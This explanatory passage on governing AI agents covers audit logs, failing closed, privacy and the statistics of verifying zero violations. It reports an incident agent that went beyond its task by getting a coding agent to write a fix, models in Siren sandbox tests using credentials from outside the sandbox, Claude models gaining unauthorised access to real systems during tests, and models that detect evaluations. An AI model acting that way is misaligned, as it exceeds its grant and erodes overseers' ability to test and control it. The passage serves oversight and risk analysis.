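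Clinton's team assessed the agent using its four risk questions and concluded that the agent read no untrusted content, because the logs and Slack messages were internal. (Logs often record text that outsiders send, such as the web addresses they request, so this conclusion depends on whether these logs leave such text out.) The agent could create documents and post messages, but it could not edit or delete anything, change permissions or contact outside systems. The worst outcome the team could think of was mildly sensitive log lines appearing in a channel that few people could access. A record of every action also went to the company's security monitoring system.

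In November 2025 Anthropic moved the agent from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 without changing its tools, permissions or prompts. Soon afterwards, during an incident, the agent found the cause of the problem in an error report before the responsible engineer had arrived. It then used Slack to ask another agent, which could write code, for a fix. The coding agent submitted one as a proposed change, and a person reviewed it before it went into the live system.

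Anthropic's staff reconstructed the decision from logs of the model's reasoning. In Clinton's retelling, the agent began with "I have done what I was asked to do", noted that the human was absent and asked what would happen if it fixed the problem itself. Anthropic kept the new behaviour, and agents now regularly ask each other for fixes during incidents while people monitor them.

Clinton estimates that the worst outcome of the new behaviour is a proposed code change containing a line from the logs. That estimate holds only if the reviewer catches faulty changes. A tired engineer who approved a faulty fix in the middle of the night could do more damage than a leaked log line.

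### Was it an escalation?

The agent arguably escalated its privileges because it went beyond its task. Anthropic had built it to run the incident process and write it up, and had given it no way to change code, but it caused a code change through the coding agent. In its logged reasoning, the agent also treated its assigned work as finished, although such reasoning does not always match how a model reaches its decision. Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation as any action beyond the minimum that the user's task requires, including messages to other agents. By that definition, the agent escalated its privileges when it sent the Slack message, before anyone had written any code.

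The incident also fits a formal definition of the confused deputy. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) sets four conditions:

1. The requester lacks a privilege. The incident agent could not write code.
2. The deputy has it. The coding agent could.
3. The requester sends the deputy a request. The incident agent did so over Slack.
4. The deputy uses the privilege as a result. The coding agent wrote the fix.

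On the other side, every step was within the permissions of whoever took it. The incident agent was allowed to post in Slack. The coding agent was meant to write code on request and submit it for review, and nobody tricked it. No one shared credentials, and a person still decided what went into the live system. The four conditions are also very broad. They cover a bank customer who cannot open the vault but gets money from it by asking a cashier, and nobody calls that an escalation. Nobody would have objected if the incident agent had woken an engineer and asked for the same fix, since its job included bringing in people who could solve the problem.

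That last comparison is the best argument against calling it an escalation, but an engineer who receives the request can ask why it is coming from an agent, and refuse. The coding agent would probably have carried out any plausible request, so permission to post in Slack amounted to permission to propose code changes.

If the task sets the limit on access, as in the manufacturer's statement, the agent's first request for code was probably a mild escalation. Clinton lists the agent's tools but mentions no written permission to request code. Once Anthropic had approved the practice, the same request was no longer an escalation. Under the manufacturer's statement, the security team would have had to withdraw the agent's access to the coding agent within an hour, and the owner of the limit could then have restored that access in writing. Zero tolerance would have delayed a useful discovery but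 not necessarily prevented it.

The case also challenges an assumption behind some defences, including Ji and colleagues', that agents escalate privileges only when hostile input prompts them. Clinton mentions a more capable model but no hostile input.

Clinton concludes that companies should limit an agent's access and actions rather than rely on beliefs about what the current model can do. The permission table supports this advice. The route from the incident agent through Slack to the coding agent existed before November 2025, and Opus 4 had not used it. A take-grant check assumes that every account will do whatever its permissions allow, so it would have found the route if someone had entered "can send requests to" as a right.

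## Recording every operation

Anthropic's staff could work out why the incident agent had asked for a code fix because they had logs of its actions and reasoning. The manufacturer needs a full record of every action, including the thousands that nobody will ask about, because under its statement even a proper action is a violation if the record lacks a required field.

### What a complete record needs

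An audit record has to meet six requirements before it can support a limit of zero.

| Requirement | How the invoice agent's log could fall short |
|---|---|
| It covers every action. | The log includes payments but not the files the agent read. |
| It tells the agent apart from the user. | A clerk and the agent share an account, so either could have made a payment. |
| It traces authority to a person. | The log names the agent and the task, but not who assigned the task. |
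| Nobody can alter it unnoticed. | The agent's own account can edit the log. |
| It lasts long enough. | The system deletes entries after 30 days, and a fraud comes to light after 90. |
| Someone reads it. | Entries pile up for a year and nobody opens them. |

Security engineers settled much of this long before agents existed. NIST's SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls for US federal systems, contains 56 controls and enhancements on auditing, according to FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability (AU)*. One of them covers what a record should contain, and STIGViewer's *Content of Audit Records* reproduces NIST's examples, which include a description of the event, the time, the source and destination addresses, user or process identifiers, the files involved and whether the event succeeded. An identifier for either the user or the process may be enough for ordinary software, but an agent's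 record needs both, because the agent chooses the steps and a person is responsible for the task.

OpenAI recommends identifying an agent by its software, the running copy, the task, and often the session together. Suppose ten copies of the invoice agent are running and one still has last month's rules. If the log names only "invoice agent", nobody can tell which payments the outdated copy made.

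Authority is easy to trace in two of the arrangements Clinton describes. In one, an agent has its own account for a single job. In the other, an employee sits at a keyboard, directs the agent and answers for the result. It becomes unclear who is accountable when an agent uses an employee's identity in systems the employee is not watching. For example, the log may show a clerk's name beside a payment the agent made while the clerk was asleep.

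It helps to record how each action was authorized. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes a stream of records from the office agent Claude Cowork that shows, for each tool action, whether the user approved it, the user rejected it, or the agent started it automatically under existing permissions. A shared identifier links everything the agent did in response to one prompt. When one agent passes work to another, the second agent's records also need the original task's identifier so that its actions can be traced back to that task.

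### Detecting changes with a hash chain

A hash function turns any text into a number of fixed length, which works as a fingerprint of the text. Logging software can chain the entries together by calculating each fingerprint from the new entry and the fingerprint before it. If rᵢ is entry number i and H is the hash function, then

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

A toy version multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the payment in pounds and keeps the last three digits. The table starts from a fingerprint of 0 and shows what happens when someone tampers with the second of three payments.

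| Entry | Original log | Second payment changed to £410 | Second payment deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| £4,200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| £310 | 710 | 810 | (none) |
| £1,150 | 120 | 820 | 550 |

An auditor who noted the final fingerprint of 120 can recalculate the chain later. If the result is 820 or 550, someone has altered the log, even though the last entry looks the same.

The toy version is easy to cheat, because changing £310 to £1,310 leaves the last three digits the same and so doesn't change any later fingerprint. Real logs use a function such as SHA-256, whose fingerprints are 256 binary digits long. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different entries with the same fingerprint.

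A forger who controls the whole log can also change an entry and recalculate every fingerprint after it. Deleting the most recent entries leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. The company can detect both kinds of tampering by copying the latest fingerprint every hour to a place that neither the agent nor the log's administrators can change. Entries written since the last copy can still be altered or deleted without detection.

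A hash chain cannot reveal an action that was never logged. Suppose the invoice agent makes an unlogged payment of £900 between the second and third entries. The fingerprints are still 200, 710 and 120, because the calculation uses only the entries in the log.

A complete log depends on when the software writes to it. The enforcement point can write an entry before it lets an action proceed, then add the result afterwards. If the server crashes between those two steps during a payment, the entry remains without a result, and staff know to check whether the payment went out. This records every action that passes through the enforcement point, but not a payment that the agent makes through the bank's website.

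Numbering the entries helps reveal records lost on the way to the log, because a missing record leaves a gap, such as entry 4,813 following entry 4,811. The numbering has to be continuous. Anthropic numbers the events in each Cowork session, but the count starts over when a paused session resumes, so no one could tell from the numbers if the last few events before the pause were missing.

### When logging fails

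The logging service will eventually fail while the agent is working. The enforcement point can then block the agent's actions or let them through unrecorded. A company that accepts no unaudited operations has to block the actions unless it can record them elsewhere.

NIST's catalogue lets each organisation decide how to respond when logging fails. Under the control reproduced in CSF Tools' *AU-5*, the organisation must alert named staff within a period it sets and take any additional actions it has chosen. NIST's examples of these actions include shutting down the system, overwriting the oldest records and no longer generating records. The organisation may also choose to do nothing beyond the alert.

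A stricter enhancement, AU-5(4), requires a full or partial shutdown or a reduced mode of operation when logging fails, unless another means of logging exists. AU-5(4) is in none of NIST's control baselines, which cover systems where a security failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. The high baseline adds only a warning when log storage is filling up and real-time alerts about failures the organisation selects. myctrl.tools' *AU-5(4) Shutdown On Failure* gives NIST's explanation that an organisation may judge a logging failure not severe enough to justify stopping its core business. The manufacturer's one-line promise about unaudited operations is therefore stricter than NIST's baseline for high-impact systems.

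Windows has a strict setting, "Shut down system immediately if unable to log security audits", that halts the machine with an error screen when it cannot write to its security log, typically because the log is full and the machine is not allowed to overwrite old entries. An administrator then has to sign in, clear the log and reset the option. Microsoft's *Audit*, the reference page for the setting, traces it to two sets of government security criteria that required systems to prevent any auditable event they could not log.

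The setting is off by default, and Microsoft warns of the risks of turning it on. An attacker can flood the log with sign-in attempts to force a shutdown. The shutdown is abrupt, so it can also damage applications or data beyond repair. In Microsoft's terms, the setting exchanges a repudiation threat, in which someone can deny having done something, for a denial-of-service threat, in which the system stops working for everyone.

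Published security advice conflicts on whether a computer should shut down when auditing fails. A configuration check from Tenable, a security software company, recommends disabling the Windows setting that does this. ATO Pathways' *Shutdown System When Auditing Failures Occur* requires Apple computers to shut down unless availability is an overriding concern.

A shutdown rule can fail. In Windows 7 and Windows Server 2008 R2, a machine set to halt when it could not log events kept running when the disk that held its log filled up. Microsoft explained that Windows treated a full disk as a separate event from a full log, which was the only one that triggered the halt. The repair files date from January 2011. Microsoft also documented the reverse fault, in which a machine crashed when its log filled up even though an administrator had set it to archive the log and continue. A company that relies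 on failing closed should therefore test its agent by breaking the logging in every way it can think of and checking that the agent stops.

### The cost of stopping

Logging that is available 99.9% of the time is down for 8.76 hours a year. An agent that takes 1,000 actions an hour either stops during those hours or performs 8,760 unaudited operations.

Better logging reduces the number of unaudited operations but does not easily bring it to zero. An agent that keeps working while the log is down would average fewer than one unaudited operation a year only if the log were down for less than 3.6 seconds a year, an availability of about 99.99999%. With two independent logs, each available 99.9% of the time, both would be down for about 32 seconds a year, leaving roughly nine operations unaudited. Two logs that share a network or a power supply would do worse, because one fault could stop both.

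Stopping the agent while the log is down would do the manufacturer little harm. It receives 240,000 invoices a year, so about 240 would arrive while the log was down, and the agent could pay them when logging resumed. Even if the whole outage came at once, a supplier would wait an extra nine hours. If an agent helped to dispatch ambulances, a nine-hour halt could lead to deaths, so its operator would have good reason to let it continue without a log and to declare a tolerance above zero for unaudited operations.

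Many companies can avoid most of this conflict with a local queue. When the main log fails, the enforcement point can store entries itself and forward them later, refusing actions only if the queue is full or broken. At 2 kilobytes per entry, an agent that performs 1,000 actions an hour produces about 48 megabytes a day, which fits easily on a server. The agent must not be able to edit the queue. People watching the main log can't see queued entries until they are forwarded, and if the server is destroyed before then, those actions end up unaudited.

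The reduced mode in AU-5(4) is another compromise. The invoice agent might keep drafting payments but stop releasing them. Each unrecorded draft would still be a violation under the manufacturer's statement, because drafting is an action. To allow this mode, the board would have to limit the rule to actions that change something outside the agent's own workspace.

Current products can fail closed on safety checks but open on logging. In Cowork's automatic approval mode, a classifier checks whether the agent's tool calls are safe, and if a check cannot run, Cowork denies the call. For logging, an administrator enters the address of the company's log collector, which has to meet several conditions for sessions that run on Anthropic's servers. If the address doesn't meet them, the administrator can still save the settings, but Anthropic states that those sessions send no events to the collector.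 Unless someone checked the collector, a company could believe it was recording these sessions when no events were arriving.

### Logged, monitored and reviewed

An action is logged if a record of it exists. It is monitored if software examines the record, usually within seconds or minutes, and can raise an alarm. It is reviewed if a person reads the record and reaches a judgement. Companies sometimes imply all three when they say "we monitor everything".

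Reviewing every record is rarely practical. An agent that takes 1,000 actions an hour around the clock produces 8.76 million records a year. At ten seconds each, reviewing them would take more than 24,000 hours, or about a year's work for 14 full-time employees. People therefore read the alarms and perhaps a sample of the other records, and they can miss violations that appear in neither.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes monitoring the company's own agents with several layers of automated checks, followed by a human response. IT Brief UK reported that only interactions that look problematic reach people, which also limits how much of the staff's work other people read. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how many problems its monitor misses in open-ended, real-world use. A violation can therefore be logged and monitored without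 ever reaching a reviewer.

NIST's catalogue has a separate control for reviewing audit records, which FedRAMP's *Audit Record Review, Analysis, and Reporting* reproduces. It requires an organisation to examine its records at a set frequency for signs of inappropriate or unusual activity, report the findings to named people, and adjust the level of review when the risk changes. The organisation chooses the frequency, but a yearly review would be a poor choice for agents, which can repeat a mistake thousands of times in an afternoon.

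Under the manufacturer's statement, an action counts as audited if its record is complete, even if nobody reads the record. But unread records cannot support the company's count of policy bypasses and privilege escalations. A board that receives a report of zero violations should ask what proportion of actions were checked by software and what proportion were reviewed by a person.

### Gaps that Anthropic has disclosed

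Anthropic has disclosed gaps in the records its products keep. In July 2026, Clinton wrote that Cowork's activity was not yet in Anthropic's formal audit logs or its Compliance API, which lets a customer's compliance staff retrieve records of how employees use Claude. Customers could still receive a live stream of Cowork's actions through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for sending such data, but only if an administrator had set it up.

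Anthropic has since closed much of the gap. Its *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announces a test version of this coverage for Enterprise customers. The API returns a transcript of each session, including prompts, responses and tool activity, with a verified user identity and timestamps. The test version excludes Claude Code used on the web or through Anthropic's developer platform, as well as sessions run on the cloud services of Amazon, Google or Microsoft. A company that relied on the API alone would have no transcripts of those sessions.

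Retention is also limited. When Cowork runs on an employee's computer, it keeps the conversation history there, where administrators cannot centrally manage or delete it. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, the Compliance API returns at most the last 30 days of these sessions, so a company that wants a longer record has to export them regularly. Anthropic also warns on that page that the OpenTelemetry stream "doesn't replace audit logging for compliance purposes".

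### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets a legal minimum for high-risk systems, but it is much lower than a record of every operation. Under Article 12, such systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The text, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* reproduces, asks for events that are relevant to three purposes:

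- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification
- helping the provider to monitor the system after it goes on the market
- helping the organisation that uses the system to monitor its operation

The Act specifies what to record only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. These systems must at least record when each use began and ended, the reference database they searched, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data other systems should record.

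Article 12 does not apply yet. A 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, postpones it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts and medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by the applicable date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030.

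Providers must also keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*).

An agent that pays suppliers' invoices is probably not a high-risk system, so Article 12 would not require the manufacturer to log anything. If the company used an agent to rank job applicants, the Act would require that agent to be capable of logging relevant events. In neither case does the Act require the company to record every operation, so the company cannot cite it as a legal obligation when employees or customers object to the recording.

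### The privacy objection

European data protection law requires organisations to limit the personal data they process to what is necessary for their purpose, a principle called data minimisation. Recording everything an agent does appears to conflict with this principle. The records could include names and bank details from invoices, and a log of an agent's work for a clerk also records the clerk's working day. The AI Act, as amended, leaves the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) unaffected apart from narrow exceptions, so it does not resolve the conflict in favour of logging.

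The company can avoid much of the conflict by recording every action without copying all the content, as OpenAI recommends. The log must show that the agent opened a particular invoice for a particular clerk at 10:42, but it doesn't have to include the invoice's text.

In July, according to Clinton, the OpenTelemetry stream from Anthropic's Cowork included the text of prompts by default, but current versions of Anthropic's desktop software leave out prompts, responses and tool inputs unless the customer turns them on. Anthropic notes that the stream always includes users' email addresses and the paths of the folders they connect. These can still be sensitive, since a folder's name might identify an employee in a disciplinary case.

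Deleting an entry breaks a hash chain. The company can avoid this by storing an invoice's text separately and putting only its fingerprint in the log. It can then delete the text after, say, 90 days without breaking the chain. The company should compute the fingerprint from the text and a long random number, which it stores and deletes with the text. Otherwise someone could recover a short piece of data, such as a phone number, by trying every possibility until one matched the fingerprint.

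These methods may delete the text that would have shown what caused a violation. Keeping records longer helps investigators but exposes more people's data to a leak. The company should base the retention period on how long its frauds and errors usually take to surface.

The objection still applies where even the bare facts are private. If employees use an agent to ask about sick leave or a harassment complaint, a record that a named person opened the harassment policy at 10:42 is revealing. The company can restrict who may open the log, forbid managers to use it for performance reviews and record every access to it. If these safeguards are not enough to justify the recording, the company should keep the agent out of that work or openly exclude the work from its zero-tolerance statement.

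## Testing whether violations are really zero

Suppose the manufacturer's invoice agent processes 3,000 invoices, the log is complete, and reviewers check every record and find no violations. These results rule out a high violation rate but not a low one, so the finance director cannot use them to tell the board that the rate is zero. A low rate can still produce many violations if the agent handles enough invoices.

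### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that an invoice leads to a violation. If the invoices are independent of each other, the chance that n of them in a row are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 1%, a run of 3,000 clean invoices would be almost impossible. If p were 0.01%, it would happen 74% of the time. Statisticians usually draw the line at the rate where a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

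(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the true violation rate could still be about 0.1% after 3,000 clean invoices, or 1,000 violations per million. Supporting a rate below one in a million takes about 3 million clean invoices. The manufacturer receives 240,000 invoices a year, so it would need twelve and a half years.

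The 95% is how often the method works. If a company tested 20 agents whose true violation rates all equaled the bound, about one would pass by luck, with no recorded violations.

The table applies the calculation to three perfect scores from the tests of enforcement software described earlier, and to two longer runs.

| Clean trials | Highest plausible rate | Violations this allows in a million trials |
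|---|---|---|
| 5 (Palumbo and colleagues' test with the merger plans) | 45% | 450,000 |
| 344 (Sistla and colleagues' attacking runs) | 0.9% | 9,000 |
| 879 (Uchibeke's contest under the strictest policy) | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The first row uses the exact formula because 3/n is a poor approximation for very short runs. Five trials provide almost no evidence about rare leaks, so the case for that software depends on its design, which blocks certain actions every time.

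The derivation assumes that trials are independent. Suppose the 3,000 invoices came from 30 suppliers, and the agent's mistakes depend entirely on each supplier's layout. The company then has closer to 30 trials, and the bound rises to about 10%. Independence also matters when a test does find violations. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, counted unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of one test. The 95% interval would be roughly 4.5% to 14.4% if the runs were independent, but they were not.

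The trials also have to resemble the agent's later work. Testing an agent on 3,000 ordinary invoices reveals little about how it will handle an invoice that a fraudster has written to mislead it. Repeating a test until it finds no violations causes a similar problem. If engineers find a violation at invoice 2,000, rewrite the agent's instructions and run the same 3,000 invoices again, a second run without violations mostly confirms that they fixed the fault they had seen. They need a run without violations on 3,000 new invoices to claim the 0.1% bound.

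### How scale defeats small rates

The chance of at least one violation in N actions is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each action has a one-in-a-million chance of a violation, the chance of at least one violation in a million actions is 63%. The table shows this chance for other rates and volumes, treating each invoice as one action.

| Rate per invoice | One month (20,000) | One year (240,000) | One million |
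|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 86% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 18% | 91% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 2% | 21% | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.2% | 2% | 10% |

An agent that violates policy once in 100,000 invoices will probably have a clean first month, and a board could easily take that as confirmation that violations are zero. But the agent has a 91% chance of at least one violation within the year.

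Suppose the board wants a 95% chance of a full year without a violation. The violation rate then has to be below about one in 4.7 million invoices. By the rule of three, showing this takes 14 million clean invoices, or 58 years of the manufacturer's business. At any invoice volume, a clean test has to be about 58 times as long as the period it is meant to cover.

Simulation makes testing on this scale more feasible. If each simulated invoice costs 5p to run, 14 million cost £700,000, and many copies of the agent can process them at once. But someone has to create the invoices, and software that generates 14 million from 500 templates will produce many similar trials and omit unusual documents that nobody thought of.

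### When reviewers miss violations

Reviewers can report zero violations because they missed the ones that occurred. If they notice each violation independently with probability d, the chance that they report zero after k violations is (1 − d)^k. When d is 50%, they will report zero a quarter of the time if there were two violations, but only about once in a thousand times if there were ten. Weak detection will therefore rarely hide a common problem completely, but it can easily hide a rare one, which is the kind that matters to a company claiming zero.

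Missed violations also loosen the rule of three, which becomes

p ≈ 3/(d·n)

The company can estimate d, the share of violations its reviewers find, by planting fake ones. If it hides 50 among the real records and the reviewers find 40, d is about 80%. This estimate is probably too high, because the company can only plant kinds of violations that somebody already knew to look for.

Two teams can also review the same records separately. Suppose the first finds 12 violations, the second finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's violations, so it probably found about half of all violations, which puts the total near 20. Between them the teams found 16, leaving about 4 undiscovered. The method gives no estimate when both teams find nothing.

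With 60,000 clean records and a detection rate of 80%, the finance director could defensibly tell the board that reviewers found no violations and that the true rate is below one in 16,000 at 95% confidence. That limit would still allow up to 15 violations a year.

A search for violations can also miss some because it leaves out relevant records. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during security tests. The company had scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan relied on a search by AI agents, which missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet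 access. Staff came across these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and found that one recorded a fourth incident, from January.

The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is much better evidence than the first scan, mainly because it covers many more transcripts. But finding the four known incidents is a weak check on d, because a method that caught only half of all incidents would still find all four one time in 16.

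Anthropic changed its risk assessment after these disclosures. Its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low" and attributes the change to greater uncertainty following the recent incidents.

Detection rates can also fall over time. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) on monitoring warns that many techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. AISI researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. If the detection rate drops from 80% to 40% while an agent continues to commit ten violations a year, the expected number of detected violations falls from eight to four, which will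 look like an improvement to the board.

### Tempting an agent on purpose

Waiting for rare violations is slow, so testers also build situations that make them more likely. In one such test, Anthropic's Siren, a model gets a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, with something useful placed just outside it. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) says the aim is to learn what models do when they escape a sandbox, and why.

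*Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test that uses 26 sandboxes. The bait is a credential, a file or a simulated internet service that would make the job easier. Nobody tells the model that it may leave, and some versions add pressure, such as a deadline or a warning about the cost of failure. The combinations produce more than 1,700 fixed scenarios, so every model faces the same ones. All the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released products.

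One of the two evaluations behind Anthropic's November 2026 figures had more than 1,800 scenarios. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them and Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, compared with 39% for the older Mythos 5. The drop from 39% is far too large to be chance, but the gap between 3.1% and 3.3% is about four scenarios, so it is no reason to prefer either of the newer models.

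Siren distinguishes reaching outside the sandbox from what Anthropic calls misaligned use, meaning use that no reasonable reading of the task would allow. Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models reached outside the sandbox in 21% to 32% of scenarios but went on to misaligned use in only 0.6% to 1.6%. Mythos 5 had a misaligned use rate of 25.8%.

The relevant figure depends on how the company words its limit. Under the manufacturer's statement, an agent violates the limit if it gains access that the task grant does not list, even if it never uses that access. The 21% to 32% range is therefore more relevant, although it includes some failed attempts. The lower figures alone would not measure compliance with that limit.

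Siren is most useful for comparing setups. Anthropic added a few sentences to the models' instructions that named the type of sandbox and set six rules, including one to stop and report when the task needs something the model does not have. This made each model 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside the sandbox. Removing the deadlines and cost warnings changed the rate by six percentage points at most. Removing text that gave the model broad authority over its machine, or told it to search thoroughly, cut the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models. An engineer at the manufacturer could apply this by deleting any sentence that gives the invoice agent "full authority" over the payment server.

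Anthropic then combined the new instructions with a tool for reporting weaknesses and an automatic check on each action. Misaligned use fell to zero in five of the six models and was 0.1% in the sixth, Mythos 5 (杨, 2026, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*). By the rule of three, zero in 1,700 scenarios is compatible with a rate of nearly 0.2%, so the five models may be no safer than Mythos 5 under these conditions. This bound assumes that the scenarios are independent, but they share 26 sandboxes. If all the scenarios in each sandbox always had the same outcome, the bound would be about 11%.

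None of these percentages is a rate for real use, as Anthropic itself stresses. To get one, a company would have to multiply two numbers:

violations per task = (share of tasks that offer such an opening) × (share of openings the agent misuses)

The evaluations estimate only how often an agent commits a violation when it has an opening. Suppose that rate is 3.1% for the manufacturer's agent too. If one task in 10,000 offers an opening, the company should expect about three violations in a million tasks, or fewer than one a year. If one task in 100 does, it should expect 74 a year. Nobody at the company knows which frequency is closer to the truth, though the engineers can make openings rarer by repairing their sandbox. The 3.1% rate may also be wrong, because a live agent has safeguards the tested models lacked but may encounter incentives to break the rules that the testers didn't anticipate.

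The results do settle one question: a company that runs any of these models cannot honestly promise zero attempts.

### Models that suspect a test

Testing for violations assumes that an agent behaves in a test roughly as it would at work. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. In 96% of cases in the institute's testing, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such evaluations check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, often by giving it a chance to misbehave.

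A model may behave better when it suspects a test, so clean results may not show how it behaves in real work. Suppose the manufacturer runs 3,000 trials without a violation, but the model's reasoning mentions the possibility of a test in 96% of them. If only the other 120 trials resemble real work, the upper bound on the violation rate rises from 0.1% to 2.5%, or 25,000 violations per million.

That calculation is pessimistic. A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, and might then do exactly what it would have done anyway. It might also raise the same suspicion in ordinary work, in which case the test would still be a fair sample. Testers can compare violation rates in runs with and without the suspicion, but when 96% of runs fall in one group, the other contains few cases. The comparison also depends on the model's written reasoning, and a model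 may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

Suspicion could also make test results look worse than a model's real behavior, because a model that believes its surroundings are fake may do things it would avoid in a real system. In the four incidents Anthropic found, the test setup described the environment to Claude as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the real internet. Testers can't fix the problem by adding a safety margin, since they don't know whether the tests overstate or understate violations.

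Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". OpenAI has also found that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). That article advises software builders to give test environments realistic data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can reveal the test. The manufacturer would therefore build its trials from copies of real invoices, with working order numbers and plausible bank details, and avoid supplier names such as "Test Company Ltd".

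### The limits of reliability testing

Engineers faced the statistical part of this problem long before AI agents existed. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined software whose failure could kill people, such as airliner flight controls. The usual target for such systems was no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, supporting that figure takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. They concluded that testing alone could not establish reliability at this level, and that no other evidence available at the time was strong enough to make up the difference.

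They also showed how little a clean record promises about the future. For someone who starts with no strong belief about the failure rate, the chance that a system with n clean trials behind it will get through the next N is about

n/(n + N)

After 60,000 clean invoices, the chance that the next 60,000 will also be clean is only about 50%. For the next 3,000 or so, it is 95%. Anyone more confident than this must be relying on something besides the clean record, such as knowledge of how the system works.

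A company can test for very rare violations with far fewer trials if it designs the agent's controls so that a violation occurs only when the model attempts a forbidden action and the enforcement point fails to block it. Engineers can test the enforcement point separately by replacing the model with a script that makes forbidden requests. If the enforcement point blocks all 3,000 requests, it probably fails less than 0.1% of the time. If the model then makes no forbidden request in another 3,000 trials, it probably attempts one in less than 0.1% of trials. Multiplying these two limits gives one in a million, from 6,000 trials instead of the 3 million needed to test for that rate directly.

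The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are unrelated, and often they won't be. An invoice in an unfamiliar currency format might lead the agent to request £42,000 instead of £420 and also confuse the software that checks the amount. If the enforcement point fails whenever the model does, the second layer adds no protection and the bound is still 0.1%. The engineers should therefore include odd formats, broken files and deliberate attacks among the script's requests.

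Unlike trials, a proof covers every request the enforcement point could receive, including ones that no tester would think of. If engineers prove that the software refuses every change to a supplier's bank details, the remaining doubt is about the proof's assumptions, as it is with proofs about permissions. Engineers can investigate those assumptions more easily than a violation rate of one in a million. A proof cannot help with rules that need judgement, such as the ban on misleading suppliers, so the company has to rely on testing for those, despite its limits.

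Staged deployment gathers evidence from real work while limiting the loss from any violation. The manufacturer's agent could start by only drafting payments, which clerks would release. If the clerks handled 120,000 invoices over six months and corrected no forbidden payment, the violation rate would be below one in 40,000, provided that they really checked. The agent could then release payments of up to £500 itself, and later of up to £5,000, with a cap on the running total at each stage. A violation in the early stages would send it back to drafting.

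Such a trial uses real invoices, which removes many of the clues that the agent is being tested. But the agent's situation changes at each stage. A fraudster has little reason to attack an agent that can only write drafts, so the first six months may show no violations because nobody attacked it.

New models may also come out before the stages are finished. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and Mythos 5.2 in November, and a company that upgraded each time would have to restart its count of clean invoices before finishing the first stage. Its evidence about the enforcement point would remain valid as long as engineers did not change that software, which is another reason to put more effort into testing the enforcement point than the model.

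## What happens after a violation

Tests and proofs make a violation less likely but don't rule one out, so the manufacturer also has to decide what its staff will do when the invoice agent commits one. Its statement promises a set response. Without one, staff would have to decide whether to halt a useful system based on a few minutes' evidence. OpenAI's staff faced that decision in June 2026 and let the system run.

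### The response, step by step

Suppose that at 10:05 on a Tuesday the agent finds an administrator's password in an old email and uses it to change a supplier's bank details. The response might run as follows:

1. Detect the violation. At 10:20 monitoring software raises an alarm, because the administrator's account has changed a supplier's record and nobody had requested a change.
2. Classify it. A security analyst finds that the change took effect and that the agent's task grant does not list the account, so this is a completed violation.
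3. Stop the agent. By 10:35 the analyst has halted every running copy, using a control outside the model, and frozen the payments waiting to go out.
4. Revoke access. The analyst suspends the agent's credential and changes the administrator's password.
5. Tell the risk owner. By 11:00 the finance director knows what happened, what has stopped and which suppliers may have to wait for their money.
6. Investigate. Staff save the logs and the altered record, restore the correct bank details, and search for the same conduct in earlier weeks and by other agents.
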